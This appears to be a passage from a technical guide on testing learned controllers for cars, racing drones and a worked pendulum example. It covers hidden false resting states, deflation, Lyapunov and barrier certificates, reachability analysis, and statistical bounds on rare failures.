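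The parameters also change with battery level and tyre wear, so Ilie and colleagues varied the most uncertain ones during training, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. A tester can vary them in the same way when rerunning each failure and near miss. If a 5 per cent change in tyre grip turns a pass into a failure, the result depends on the model as much as on the controller.

Larger changes, such as a patch of ice, move the plant's limit. The planner in *Adaptive Trajectory Planning and Optimization at Limits of Handling* (Svensson, Bujarbaruah and colleagues, 2019) recalculates the permitted tyre forces whenever the friction estimate changes. In simulation, it avoided obstacles better than an equivalent planner with fixed limits. The paper assumes a good friction estimate is available, so if a learned controller receives such an estimate, the tester should also try a wrong or late one.

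Some recent vehicle models are themselves learned. Ilie and colleagues cite a physics-informed diffusion model, a kind of generative network, among the methods that have drifted full-size cars. Such a model may fit the data better than a tyre formula, but a false resting state in a simulation can come from the model rather than the controller. Repeating the run with a second, separately trained model helps show which of the two caused it.

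### Steady states that depend on more than two numbers

For the car that Rucco and colleagues studied, speed and cornering acceleration narrow the possible steady turns to two. A learned controller's commands, however, depend on everything it observes. The recovery network receives 14 numbers: two velocities, two path errors, the rotation rate, the sideslip angle, the average wheel speed, the track's curvature at five points ahead, and its width at two.

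A tester who traces steady turns over speed and curvature, with the track width fixed at 2.2 metres, learns nothing about a track 3 metres wide, even with the same car and bend. If the network steers differently on the wider track, the closed loop may settle into a different turn or lose a stable one. These changes look like inconsistency in a test log because runs at the same speed on the same bend end differently.

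Tracing all 14 inputs together is impractical, so the tester can repeat the two-number trace with a few realistic values of each remaining input, then concentrate on the inputs that change the result. A designer can also reduce the number of cases by using only inputs that stay the same when the whole scene moves or rotates. The network in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) is designed this way, so a result from one corner of a test hall should apply in another.

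### Memory in the controller or its sensors

A vehicle trace assumes that the car's present state determines what happens next. If the controller has memory, two runs can start with the same position, speed and tilt but end differently because of what happened earlier.

The memory can be outside the network. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone flown by a network with three layers of 64 neurons. The network gets its estimate of the drone's state from a Kalman filter, a program that updates its previous estimate with each new sensor reading. In violent turns, thrust and vibration pushed the accelerometer beyond its limit of 16 times gravity. The false readings corrupted the filter's estimate, and the drone crashed several times, mostly while diving from one gate through another directly below it.

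Bahnam and colleagues fixed this by replacing the accelerometer's readings with a drone model's predictions whenever the two differed too much. With one network, the drone crashed in two of four flights without the correction and in none of three with it. Seven flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but a replay of the sensor logs showed that the corrected filter would have kept tracking the drone until it hit the gate.

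A plant can also have states that the controller can't observe. Ilie and colleagues used a real car whose steering motor does not report its angle. In their easiest test, the wheels were already turned about 15 degrees when the network took over.

The tester can check a controller for memory by bringing the plant to the same physical state along several routes and comparing the outcomes. If they differ, the internal states of the network and filter belong among the starting variables. A search for the worst case then needs to include the seconds before the dangerous manoeuvre, because the filter's errors arise then.

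### Severity and distance from failure

Vehicle engineers make a manoeuvre harder in small steps and expect failures to appear in the last few. Learned controllers often follow this pattern. Ilie and colleagues tested their network on the real car from three starting states of increasing difficulty. The network recovered in 100, 96.6 and 50 per cent of runs, compared with 70, 13.3 and 0 per cent for the Stanley controller. Among the networks that Bahnam and colleagues trained, the faster ones were generally less reliable.

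The pattern depends on a good measure of difficulty, and distance from normal driving is a poor one. In simulations by Ilie and colleagues, the Stanley controller rarely succeeded unless the car's rotation was already reducing its sideslip. It usually failed when the car had the same sideslip but was rotating at the same rate in the opposite direction.

Harder training does not necessarily move the limit outwards. Ilie and colleagues trained a network only on recovery, without racing first, and it succeeded from 94 states. When they trained it on a wider range of slides, it succeeded from only 87, or 92 if they widened the range gradually.

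Some failures also occur at mild settings. The four-legged robot, for example, fell on flat ground because of small sensor errors and changed commands. Testers will miss such failures if they stop testing easy settings after a few successful runs, so it is safer to search for the worst case at every level of difficulty, including the lowest.

### A failure that a trace from upright misses

Ordinary continuation finds only the steady states connected to its starting point. *The computation of disconnected bifurcation diagrams* (Farrell, Beentjes and Birkisson, 2016) points out that a small asymmetry can split a connected diagram into pieces. Trained networks are rarely symmetric, so their diagrams may be split in this way.

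Take the one-neuron pendulum controller with $k=10$ and $d=2$, and suppose that training left an error in one narrow range of tilts. The error adds an outward torque of

$$e(\theta)=a\,\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{|\theta-0.18|}{0.04}\right),$$

which peaks at $a$ newton-metres at a tilt of 0.18 radians and is exactly zero below 0.14 and above 0.22. Three extra ReLU neurons could produce it.

When the rod is at rest, gravity pulls it outwards as strongly as a motor torque of $5\sin\theta$. Without the error, the controller therefore has a surplus torque towards upright of

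$$R(\theta)=2\tanh(5\theta)-5\sin\theta .$$

| Tilt (rad) | Controller's torque (N m) | Torque needed against gravity (N m) | Surplus $R$ (N m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.30 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.395 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0 |

The surplus is largest at a tilt of about 0.18 radians, where an error must exceed 0.54 newton-metres to cancel it. A smaller error would be enough at any other tilt.

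With $a=0.8$, the error exceeds the surplus by 0.26 newton-metres at its peak. The two are equal at 0.167 and 0.193 radians, so the rod has two new resting states. The rod moves outwards between these angles and inwards on either side, so the state at 0.167 is unstable and the one at 0.193 is stable. A rod that settles at 0.193 radians stays tilted by about 11 degrees.

Ordinary checks would miss this. The error is zero near upright, so the eigenvalues there are still $-3\pm2.4i$. The error averages only 0.04 newton-metres, or 2 per cent of the motor's maximum torque, over all the resting tilts from which the original controller recovers. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues prove that motions starting close enough to the target end within a distance of it proportional to the largest command error anywhere, not the average, and a few random samples could easily miss that peak.

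In the upright state, the rod stays at $\theta=0$ as $a$ increases from 0 to 0.8. At $a\approx0.54$ a fold creates the two new states at a tilt of 0.18, and they move apart as $a$ grows. Their branch never touches the upright one, so tracing the upright state shows no change.

#### Finding it with scattered starts

The simplest remedy is to release the rod from rest at many tilts. Integrating the equation of motion shows that a rod released between about 0.167 and 0.23 radians ends at the false resting state. When released from a larger tilt, it enters the faulty range fast enough to pass through and reach upright.

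The trap covers about 8 per cent of the tilts from which the original controller recovers. If 16 releases are spaced 0.05 radians apart, at least one must land in it. Twenty random releases would all miss it about 19 per cent of the time, and 50 would all miss it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Pushing the rod from upright towards the faulty side gives an odder result:

| Push (rad/s) | Outcome |
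|---|---|
| Below about 1.04 | Returns to upright |
| About 1.04 to 1.15 | Sticks at 0.193 rad |
| About 1.15 to 1.37 | Returns to upright |
| Above about 1.37 | Falls |

A tester who tries pushes of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 radians per second sees three recoveries and a fall, which looks like an ordinary limit. A test that counts only falls also misses the stuck rod, so the tester has to check where each run ends.

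#### Finding it with equations

Farrell and colleagues' remedy is deflation, which changes the equation so that Newton's method cannot return to a solution it has already found. For the pendulum, the tester would replace $R(\theta)-e(\theta)=0$ by

$$\left(\frac{1}{\theta^2}+1\right)\big(R(\theta)-e(\theta)\big)=0 .$$

The new factor grows so quickly near upright that the left-hand side no longer approaches zero there. All the other solutions remain.

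From a first guess of 0.1 radians, ordinary Newton steps go to −0.047, then 0.004, and then converge to upright. With deflation, the steps from the same guess go to 0.177, 0.166 and then 0.167, where the unstable false state is. A first guess of 0.12 leads to the stable false state at 0.193. Upright cannot be the first guess, because the deflated equation is zero divided by zero there.

Farrell and colleagues apply deflation at every step of a trace, using the known solutions as first guesses, and then follow any new branch they find. *ff-bifbox* (2025), a toolbox for much larger systems, includes a version of deflation that needs only a few extra calculations per Newton step.

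Deflation isn't guaranteed to find every solution. It worked in the pendulum because the first Newton step happened to land inside the faulty range, and that step could have jumped over a narrower one. Farrell and colleagues prove that, for smooth equations, the deflated method converges from any guess close enough to a solution not yet found. The guess must be closer when the equations bend more sharply, so narrow errors are the hardest to find.

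Tracing in another parameter can also reach false states that are disconnected in the first. If the tester applies a steady outward torque and increases it from zero, the rod leans further until the branch turns back at 0.51 newton-metres. Following the branch past that turn leads back to zero torque at two false states, the first at 0.167 radians and the second, after another turn, at 0.193. This works for the pendulum because exactly one outside torque holds the rod at each tilt, but plants with more variables may have branches that no convenient parameter connects.

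These searches for resting states would all miss the spinning orbits that Cyranka and colleagues proved exist. Finding those orbits requires longer simulations or the orbit equations.

#### Removing the false resting state

*Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) explains how training can favour a resting state away from the goal. Training rewards the network for staying near the goal until the episode ends, so it does not penalise a slow drift afterwards. Tests several times as long as a training episode can expose the drift.

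The proposed fix gives the network the accumulated error as an extra input. If the rod stuck at 0.193 radians, this input would keep growing, and a suitable network would increase its torque until the rod moved. The proof guarantees a single resting state, at the goal, but assumes that all motions in the region converge towards each other exponentially, which training alone does not ensure. The extra input also gives the controller memory, which the tester must include among the starting variables.

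### Feedback added by the projection operator

The projection operator in the method used by Rucco and colleagues adds its own feedback, $K(\alpha-x)$, to keep the simulation close to a desired curve. This causes no trouble when the optimiser chooses the controls, because the aim is to find a motion the car can perform. If a tester puts a learned controller into the same software, the simulated car may respond to both the network and $K$.

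Suppose the pendulum controller has $k=4$, which is too low to balance the rod because the rod needs $k>5$. If the projection operator adds 2 newton-metres of correction per radian, the total is 6 and the simulated rod stays up.

The same correction removes the false resting state from the example above. At 0.18 radians, the correction adds 0.36 newton-metres to the surplus of 0.54, and the total of 0.90 exceeds the error of 0.8. So the rod returns to upright in the calculation, but it would stick on the real machine.

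The tester can check for this by simulating the learned controller again from the computed starting state, with the computed disturbance and $K$ set to zero. A different outcome means the added feedback was hiding the controller's behaviour. Multiple shooting and direct collocation avoid the problem because they add no feedback.

### What carries over

No controller, learned or not, can get more force from a tyre than friction allows, so an acceleration-limit diagram still separates fair tests from impossible ones.

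Increasing test severity gradually also remains useful, provided the tester does not treat a pass at one level as proof that the controller would pass at every easier level. Gradual testing shows how performance declines and protects the hardware from an unexpectedly violent first test.

Warm starts, in which each calculation begins from an earlier solution, also work in training. Ilie and colleagues began recovery training with the racing network's weights, and the resulting network recovered from 15 more states than the network trained on recovery alone. Bahnam and colleagues trained their fastest network starting from an earlier, slower one.

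A search that starts from a known failure tends to find the same kind of failure again. Svensson and colleagues address a similar problem in planning, where an optimiser that starts with a path to the left of an obstacle may never try the right. At each update, they generate many simple candidate paths and discard those that would need too much grip or hit something. The optimiser then starts from the remaining path that scores best, or from the previous solution if that scores better. A tester can likewise combine the last known failure with new gusts, starting states and sensor errors.

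Attention to model error matters even more for learned controllers than in vehicle work, because a controller can learn to rely on any mistake in the simulator. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* varies the paths, starting states, tyre parameters and disturbances during training. Testers can vary the same quantities, preferably over wider ranges than the designer used.

### Evidence from racing, drifting and drone flight

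Learned controllers have transferred well from simulation to real machines. Bahnam and colleagues trained a network entirely in simulation, then used it to fly a real drone without further training. In April 2025 the drone won a competition in Abu Dhabi and beat three world-champion pilots in knockout races, using one camera and motion sensors on board. It reached about 100 kilometres per hour, and its best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds.

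They also simulated each network 100 times, varying all the drone's parameters by up to 30 per cent, and the average lap times were close to those of the real flights. On the fastest run, the measured forces sometimes fell outside even this range, but the drone still finished.

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone trained in simulation flew a lap in 5.10 seconds without further training, while a champion-level human took 5.19. The network that Ilie and colleagues trained kept its advantage over the Stanley controller on the real car. *At the Limit* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a generative controller drifted accurately in circles and figure-eights, even with noise, but the tests used a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the car.

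These results suggest that a learned controller can be useful even if testers haven't traced every branch. They also show that wide variation in training can make up for a good deal of model error.

Lap times are weaker evidence about rare failures. They come only from completed flights, which mostly stay close to the intended path, so they would not reveal a false resting state or a narrow range of bad commands elsewhere. Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator predicted real crash rates less well than real lap times because it left out errors in the camera-based position estimate. Their most reliable network completed 88.4 per cent of 43 real flights, and they attribute most of its failures to hardware or development problems.

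Accurate position measurements also helped some of the systems. The drone that lapped in 5.10 seconds and the car that recovered from slides both relied on motion-capture cameras around the test area. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a racing drone that beat professional pilots in an arena with such equipment but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it. The pilots and arenas differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the measurements. But a simulation that gives the network its exact position cannot reproduce the accelerometer and camera faults behind several of the crashes Bahnam and colleagues describe.

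## Stating how much of the envelope has been shown safe

At the end of a test campaign, the tester has a list of failures, a much longer list of passes and perhaps a proof for part of the operating envelope. Let $E$ be the envelope and $R$ the states in it from which the controller meets its requirement. If $C$ is the set that a proof covers and $F$ the set of starting states that failed, then

$$C\subseteq R\subseteq E\setminus F .$$

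The states proved safe, $C$, bound the safe region from inside, and the states shown to fail, $F$, bound it from outside. Failures can come from a search or from a proof that a bad orbit exists. The states in neither $C$ nor $F$ are unknown. Simulated runs shrink this unknown part very slowly, because each run settles only the states along its own path, which has no area.

### Lyapunov functions and their level sets

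A Lyapunov function $V$ gives each state a number, rather like an energy, that the closed loop always reduces. Put the target at $x=0$ and write $g(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$ for one step of the closed loop. The conditions on a region $X$ are then $V(0)=0$ and, for every other state in $X$,

$$V(x)>0,\qquad V(g(x))-V(x)<0 .$$

These conditions do not make all of $X$ safe, because the plant can leave $X$ while $V$ is still falling. The proof covers only a level set, the states in $X$ with $V(x)\le c$ for a small enough $c$. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) find $c$ by taking a larger region that contains every state the plant can reach from $X$ in one step. They choose $c<c^*$, where $c^*$ is the lowest value of $V$ in the part of this region outside $X$. A run that starts in the level set has a lower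 $V$ one step later, so $V$ is still below $c^*$ and the plant is still in $X$. It is therefore still in the level set, and the same argument applies at every later step.

The pendulum with the weak motor and the clipped controller ($k=10$, $d=2$) is simple enough to do by hand. In continuous time the last condition becomes $\dot V<0$. Take

$$V=(\omega+3\theta)^2+24\theta^2 .$$

While the motor is not saturated, $\dot V\approx-90\theta^2-6\omega^2$, which is negative everywhere except upright and at rest. Once the motor saturates, it cannot brake some fast outward swings hard enough, and $V$ rises. Among the states where this happens, $V$ is lowest, at about 1.57, near a tilt of 0.13 radians and a speed of 0.67 radians per second. The proof therefore covers the ellipse $V\le1.56$.

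This ellipse includes every rod at rest within 0.22 radians of upright and every push from upright of up to 1.25 radians per second. The true limits are 0.41 radians and 1.56 radians per second. If the declared envelope permits resting tilts of up to 0.5 radians, the proof covers 43 per cent of them, and the rod falls in simulation from another 18 per cent. The remaining 39 per cent pass in simulation but have not been proved safe. A proof using a different $V$ might cover some of them.

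### Using counterexamples to find a certificate

For a neural controller, a computer usually has to search for $V$ as well. Ledesma Martin and Pauli represent it by a second network and proceed roughly as follows:

1. Train $V$ on sampled states, with a penalty wherever it fails to fall.
2. Search for violations by gradient ascent on $V(g(x))-V(x)$ from many random starts. Add any that turn up to the training data and keep training.
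3. Divide $X$ into cells and compute an upper bound on $V(g(x))-V(x)$ over each cell. If every bound is negative, the proof is complete.
4. Otherwise, add the states that the verifier returns to the training data and go back to step 1.

The gradient search finds most violations with little computation, but only step 3 covers every state. In that step, the verifier replaces the plant's equations with linear upper and lower bounds. It uses a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that could be on or off, and a mixed-integer solver works through the combinations. A positive bound does not prove that a violation exists, because the linear bounds may be too loose.

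Ledesma Martin and Pauli first taught the controller to imitate a standard linear controller, then trained it along with $V$. They tested several kinds of certificate on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, each with two state variables. Average times for training, proof and enlargement of the region ranged from 73 to 359 seconds. On the pendulum, the best neural certificate covered more than twice the area of a plain quadratic function like the one above. On the vehicle, the quadratic covered 2.3 times as much as the best neural certificate after enlargement, so a quadratic is worth trying first.

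Their pendulum is also much easier than the one with the weak motor, because its motor can deliver about eight times the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal. The checked region extends to 12 radians, nearly two full turns. The plant model uses explicit Euler steps of 0.05 seconds, so the proof applies to that simulation and not directly to a rod moving in continuous time.

The proof also leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease in $V$ is too close to zero to verify numerically. A run could in principle settle into a tiny oscillation there. The eigenvalue test can rule this out only if the tester also shows that its conclusion holds across the whole neighbourhood. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) presents a method meant to verify the conditions right up to the target.

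### Barrier functions

If the requirement is only to avoid certain states, a barrier function $B$ is enough. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the conditions for permitted starting states $S_0$, unsafe states $S_u$ and some constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$B(x)\le0 \text{ on } S_0,\qquad B(x)>0 \text{ on } S_u,\qquad B(g(x))\le\lambda B(x) \text{ outside } S_u .$$

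A run starts with $B\le0$, and the third condition keeps $B\le0$ at every later step, so the states with $B\le0$ form a forward-invariant set. This set contains no unsafe states.

A barrier does not require the plant to reach its target, so the pendulum that sticks at a false resting state could still satisfy a barrier that excludes tilts beyond 0.4 radians. Proving that the plant also recovers requires a Lyapunov function.

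### Computing reachable sets through a network

These proofs require bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs. Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to compute them. If a layer's input intervals have midpoints $m$ and half-widths $r$, then its output intervals before the ReLU have midpoints $Wm+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and biases. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the input intervals for the next layer.

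Intervals are often far too wide because they ignore how the quantities depend on one another. Take the plant $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$ with the controller

$$u=-\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big],$$

which equals $-x/2$, so the state halves at every step. From a start between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats $x$ and the two neurons as independent and gives −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the true range is about ±0.001, and the computed one is about ±58.

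Linear bounds keep the dependence on $x$. For $-1\le x\le1$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\ge x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le(1-x)/2$, so

$$x_{k+1}\le x-\frac x2+\frac{1-x}{4}=\frac{x+1}{4}\le\frac12 ,$$

which is exactly right. The lower bound follows by symmetry.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN automates this for large expressions that combine the plant, the controller and a certificate. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) explains how it works backwards from the output, replacing each nonlinear operation with linear bounds until only the input remains. Before computing these bounds, the verifier runs a quick gradient search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it bounds the whole region at once, then repeatedly splits the region wherever the bound is inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The result is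 "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and a tester should count "unknown" as part of the gap between $C$ and $F$.

Repeating the calculation gives sets $\hat X_1,\hat X_2,\dots$ that contain every state the plant can reach after one step, two steps and so on. If none of them contains an unsafe state, every run from the starting box is safe for that many steps. If the last set also fits inside a proved level set, those runs remain safe from then on.

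Reachability analysis can also work backwards from a target. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) computes sets along a planned path. From every state in one set, some permitted command takes the plant into the next set despite any permitted disturbance. The sets give an inner bound on the plant's limit. A network trained to follow them may still choose the wrong command, so the paper checks the trained network separately with a statistical method.

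### Proofs for a finished controller

Testers usually receive a finished controller, but many proof methods adjust the controller until a proof succeeds. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) looks for invariant sets without changing the controller. It starts from the fact that if a verifier shows that one step takes a box $D$ into itself, $g(D)\subseteq D$, then no run that starts in $D$ ever leaves it.

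For the pendulum, no box of tilts and speeds can pass this check, because at the corner with the largest tilt and outward speed, the next tilt is even larger. Song and colleagues therefore train an invertible network that maps the state to new coordinates in which a box can pass. They verify the box with alpha-beta-CROWN and map it back to a curved set of real states.

Researchers found an invariant set for each of 45 controllers trained by reinforcement learning: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a cart and pole, and five for a simplified vertical-takeoff aircraft. An existing method, which normally trains the controller as well as searching for the set, found none when they held the controller fixed.

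The table compares these sets with the regions that Ledesma Martin and Pauli proved. Areas and volumes are in the plants' own units. The figures for Ledesma Martin and Pauli are averages for the best neural certificate before enlargement, with the share of the checked region. The figures for Song and colleagues are medians, with the share of a box that domain experts chose as desirable.

| Study | Plant | State variables | Proved area or volume | Share |
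|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 132 | 23% |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Path-following vehicle | 2 | 13.6 | 38% |
| Song and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 1.31 | 73% |
| Song and colleagues | Cart and pole | 4 | 0.35 | 39% |
| Song and colleagues | Simplified aircraft | 6 | 0.012 | 0.02% |

The hand-made ellipse for the weak pendulum has an area of 1.00, not far below the 1.31 that Song and colleagues found for the same task with other controllers.

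None of these percentages is a share of the true safe region, which is unknown in both studies. Volume also exaggerates the loss in high dimensions. For example, a set that reaches 80 per cent of the way across in each of six directions can have only 26 per cent of the volume. This effect explains only part of the aircraft result. The median widths are between 51 and 119 per cent of the preferred widths in five of the six directions and 18 per cent in the other. The set fills only about 0.3 per cent of the box that just encloses it, so it must be thin and slanted. A report should give both the widths and the volume, because a state can lie well within the range of every variable and still be outside such a set.

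### Where size, memory and cameras stop proofs

When the region is split into pieces, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does with a grid. Dividing the range of each of a rigid drone's 12 state variables into eight gives about 69 billion pieces. Better bounds reduce the number of pieces needed, but it still grows exponentially. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), interval methods often give useless bounds on large regions. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact verification is hard to scale to deeper networks as well as larger state spaces.

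A controller's memory adds state variables to the closed loop. With 64 memory cells and a six-variable plant, the loop has 70 state variables, and the proof has to cover every combination of plant and memory values that can occur. If it also covers combinations that never occur, it may fail because of one that doesn't matter in practice.

If the controller uses a camera, the proof also needs a model of the image the camera produces in each state. If the verifier lets every pixel vary freely, it includes images that no camera could take. It is easier to assume a limit on the error in the position estimated from the images, and prove safety for every error within that limit. The tester then needs separate evidence that the limit holds, including in glare, darkness and motion blur.

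### Repairing a certificate after deployment

A certificate can stop being valid after deployment, for example when someone leaves a pallet in a warehouse robot's path. Lv and colleagues repair the certificate only in a box around the new obstacle. They first keep the controller fixed and recalculate only the last layer of the barrier network, a linear program that is quick to solve. If that fails, they adjust the controller as well, and as a last resort they retrain both inside the box.

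The repair checks the barrier conditions at grid points and requires a safety margin at each. If a condition's value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and every state is within $\eta$ of a grid point, a margin of $L\eta$ ensures that the condition also holds between grid points. The repair also checks the states where the plant crosses between the original region and the box, to ensure that a safe value under one certificate leads to a safe value under the other.

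Lv and colleagues tried this on four benchmark systems. Handling the first new obstacle took 50 to 932 seconds, and the next two took 11 to 86 seconds each because the method could reuse an earlier repair. Retraining everything for the first obstacle took 1,114 to 1,516 seconds on three of the systems and had not succeeded on the fourth after two hours.

The size of the box affected the results on two of the four systems, a pendulum and a car that has to climb out of a valley. Shrinking the default margin around the obstacle by 40 per cent left too little room for any repair, and enlarging it by 40 per cent made local retraining necessary.

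A machine already moving towards the obstacle would have to stop first, because even the quickest repair is too slow. If the repair changes the controller, the tester also has to repeat the tests inside the box, since the old results came from a different controller.

### What random tests without a failure show

Random testing replaces certainty about a region with a limit on the probability of failure. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound

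$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n .$$

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 0.16 per cent. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails would take about three million runs without a failure.

The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the runs. Suppose the tester runs the faulty pendulum controller, which traps a rod released between 0.167 and 0.23 radians. The rod is released at rest, with its tilt drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 radians. Only 0.04 per cent of these releases land in the trap, so there is a 29 per cent chance that none of 3,000 runs does. If none does, the resulting bound of 0.1 per cent is correct for releases drawn this way. But if tilts in service are spread evenly over the range from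 which the sound controller recovers, about 8 per cent of the rods will stick.

If the four-legged robot does not fall in 1,000 trials of a random push test, the upper bound on its fall rate is 0.3 per cent, but only for random pushes of that kind. The adversary that Shi and colleagues trained toppled the robot every time, using pushes no stronger than those in the random test.

The runs also have to be independent. Ten gusts in one long flight may count for less than ten separate flights, and runs chosen by a search algorithm don't count. If the designer retrains the controller after a failure, the count starts again.

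### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Importance sampling makes failures common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. Let $q_0$ be the probability density of disturbances in service and $q$ the density used for testing. The estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{q_0(w_i)}{q(w_i)} ,$$

so a failure caused by a disturbance that the tester made 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure.

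Suppose pushes on the pendulum follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.39 radians per second. A push of more than 1.56 to the right then has a probability of about 3 in 100,000. Estimating this probability to within about 10 per cent takes around 3 million ordinary runs. If the tester instead centres the pushes on 1.56, half of the runs end in a fall, and about 450 runs are enough.

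The same example shows how the method can mislead. A push of 1.56 to the left is just as likely in service, but the shifted distribution almost never produces one. The estimate is therefore half the true probability of a fall, although its calculated error looks small. A tester should search for failures first and make sure that $q$ covers every kind found. Drawing some of the runs from $q_0$ is also wise, in case the search missed a kind of failure.

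Multilevel splitting doesn't need a testing distribution. It breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events, such as the rod's speed reaching 60, 80 and then 100 per cent of the speed that the motor can stop:

$$p=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_m .$$

The tester simulates many runs, keeps those that reach the first level, copies them from that point and continues each copy with new random disturbances. The fraction of copies that reach the next level estimates the next factor in the failure probability. With five levels of probability 0.1 each, the failure probability is 1 in 100,000. In the ideal case, 1,000 runs per level estimate this probability with a standard error of about 21 per cent of its true value, whereas 5,000 ordinary runs would most likely produce no failures.

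Splitting needs a score that rises steadily as a run approaches failure, so a poorly scaled margin can make it copy the wrong runs. It also needs randomness during the run, because if only the starting state is random, every copy repeats the original. In that case, the tester has to vary the starting states slightly instead.

### What conformal bounds promise

Conformal prediction bounds a score, such as the largest tracking error in a run, without assuming anything about the shape of its distribution. The tester runs the system $n$ times and sorts the scores. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the next run's score will be no larger than the score in position

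$$\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil .$$

For $n=99$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is the largest of the 99 scores. If the new run comes from the same conditions as the others, each of the 100 runs is equally likely to have the largest score.

The 99 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the tester might have drawn, and any one set may have missed the bad cases by luck. To be 95 per cent confident about the set actually drawn, the tester can claim only about 97 per cent. This agrees with the zero-failure bound of $3/99$, so conformal prediction gives no more certainty than that bound does from the same runs.

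The bound is also not guaranteed to hold from every starting state. A controller that always fails in the most difficult 1 per cent of conditions can satisfy a 99 per cent bound. The bound applies to a single run, and a 1 per cent chance of exceeding it in each run becomes a 63 per cent chance of exceeding it at least once in 100 independent runs. Xu and colleagues describe their conformal check as formal verification, but the guarantee is statistical and depends on future runs resembling the test runs.

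*SCORE* (2026) applies extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, to regions of attraction. Such methods use the worst observed cases to estimate how bad unseen ones could be. These estimates need care near a stability limit, because a score such as the pendulum's peak tilt gives little warning before the rod falls.

### Proofs under an imperfect model or broad testing

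Researchers disagree about how useful a proof is when its plant model has errors that aren't known exactly. Li, Zhong and colleagues argue that safety-critical uses need guarantees that testing alone cannot provide. Song and colleagues add that certification authorities have little reason to approve a controller they cannot verify. The case for proofs is strongest for narrow faults like the pendulum's false resting state, which thousands of random runs can miss.

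However, a proof covers only what its model includes. Flight tests revealed the false accelerometer readings that crashed Bahnam and colleagues' racing drone, but a model with perfect sensors would not include them. A proof can also hold for the simulator but not for the real machine. A proof for the time step used in training, for instance, would not have ruled out the spinning that Cyranka and colleagues found at half that step.

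Proofs can allow for model error if somebody can put a limit on it. The requirement becomes

$$V\big(g(x)+e\big)<V(x)\qquad\text{for every } \|e\|\le\bar e ,$$

at least on the boundary of the level set, so that no permitted error can push the plant out. For the pendulum, the ellipse $V\le1.56$ has practically no room for error, because $V$ stops falling just outside it. The smaller ellipse $V\le0.86$ remains invariant under any unmodelled torque of up to about 0.47 newton-metres, however it varies over time. Tests bound the same quantity from the other side, since a steady torque of about 1.0 newton-metres topples the rod.

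A proof that assumes a limit on a model's error applies only if that limit holds. For instance, *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Li, Swensen and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) assumes a bound on the error of a linear approximation throughout the operating region, and guarantees only that the plant ends up near the target. For a real machine, the evidence for such a bound comes from measurements, so a proof about hardware always rests partly on testing.

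The proof should carry more weight where the tester has measured the model error and found it well below the permitted limit. This is easiest in ordinary operation. Where tyres slide or airflow separates, the error is larger and harder to measure, and broad testing deserves more of the budget. Tests inside the proved region also measure the model error at each recorded time step, and these measurements can confirm or refute the assumption behind the proof. The search for failures can then concentrate on the states that the proof does not cover.

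### What a test report should state

A reader can check a safety claim only if the report separates what the tester proved, what failed and what nobody examined. The table shows the main entries for the weak pendulum with the clipped controller. The search budget is invented for illustration, and the other figures come from earlier calculations.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Continuous-time equation of motion, torque limit of 2 N m, no friction, exact sensors, no delay |
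| Limit tested | The controller's: return to upright without swinging round. The plant's limit for a push from upright is 1.56 rad/s |
| Search budget | 3,000 random pushes from a stated distribution, and 50 gradient searches over pushes, torques and sensor errors |
| Failures found | A push just over 1.56 rad/s, a steady torque of about 1.0 N m, or a constant angle error of 0.21 rad |
| Proved region | $V\le1.56$ without disturbances, and $V\le0.86$ with any extra torque of up to 0.47 N m |
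| Not covered | Resting tilts between 0.22 and 0.41 rad have no proof. No tests of delay, friction, a weakening motor or several disturbances together |

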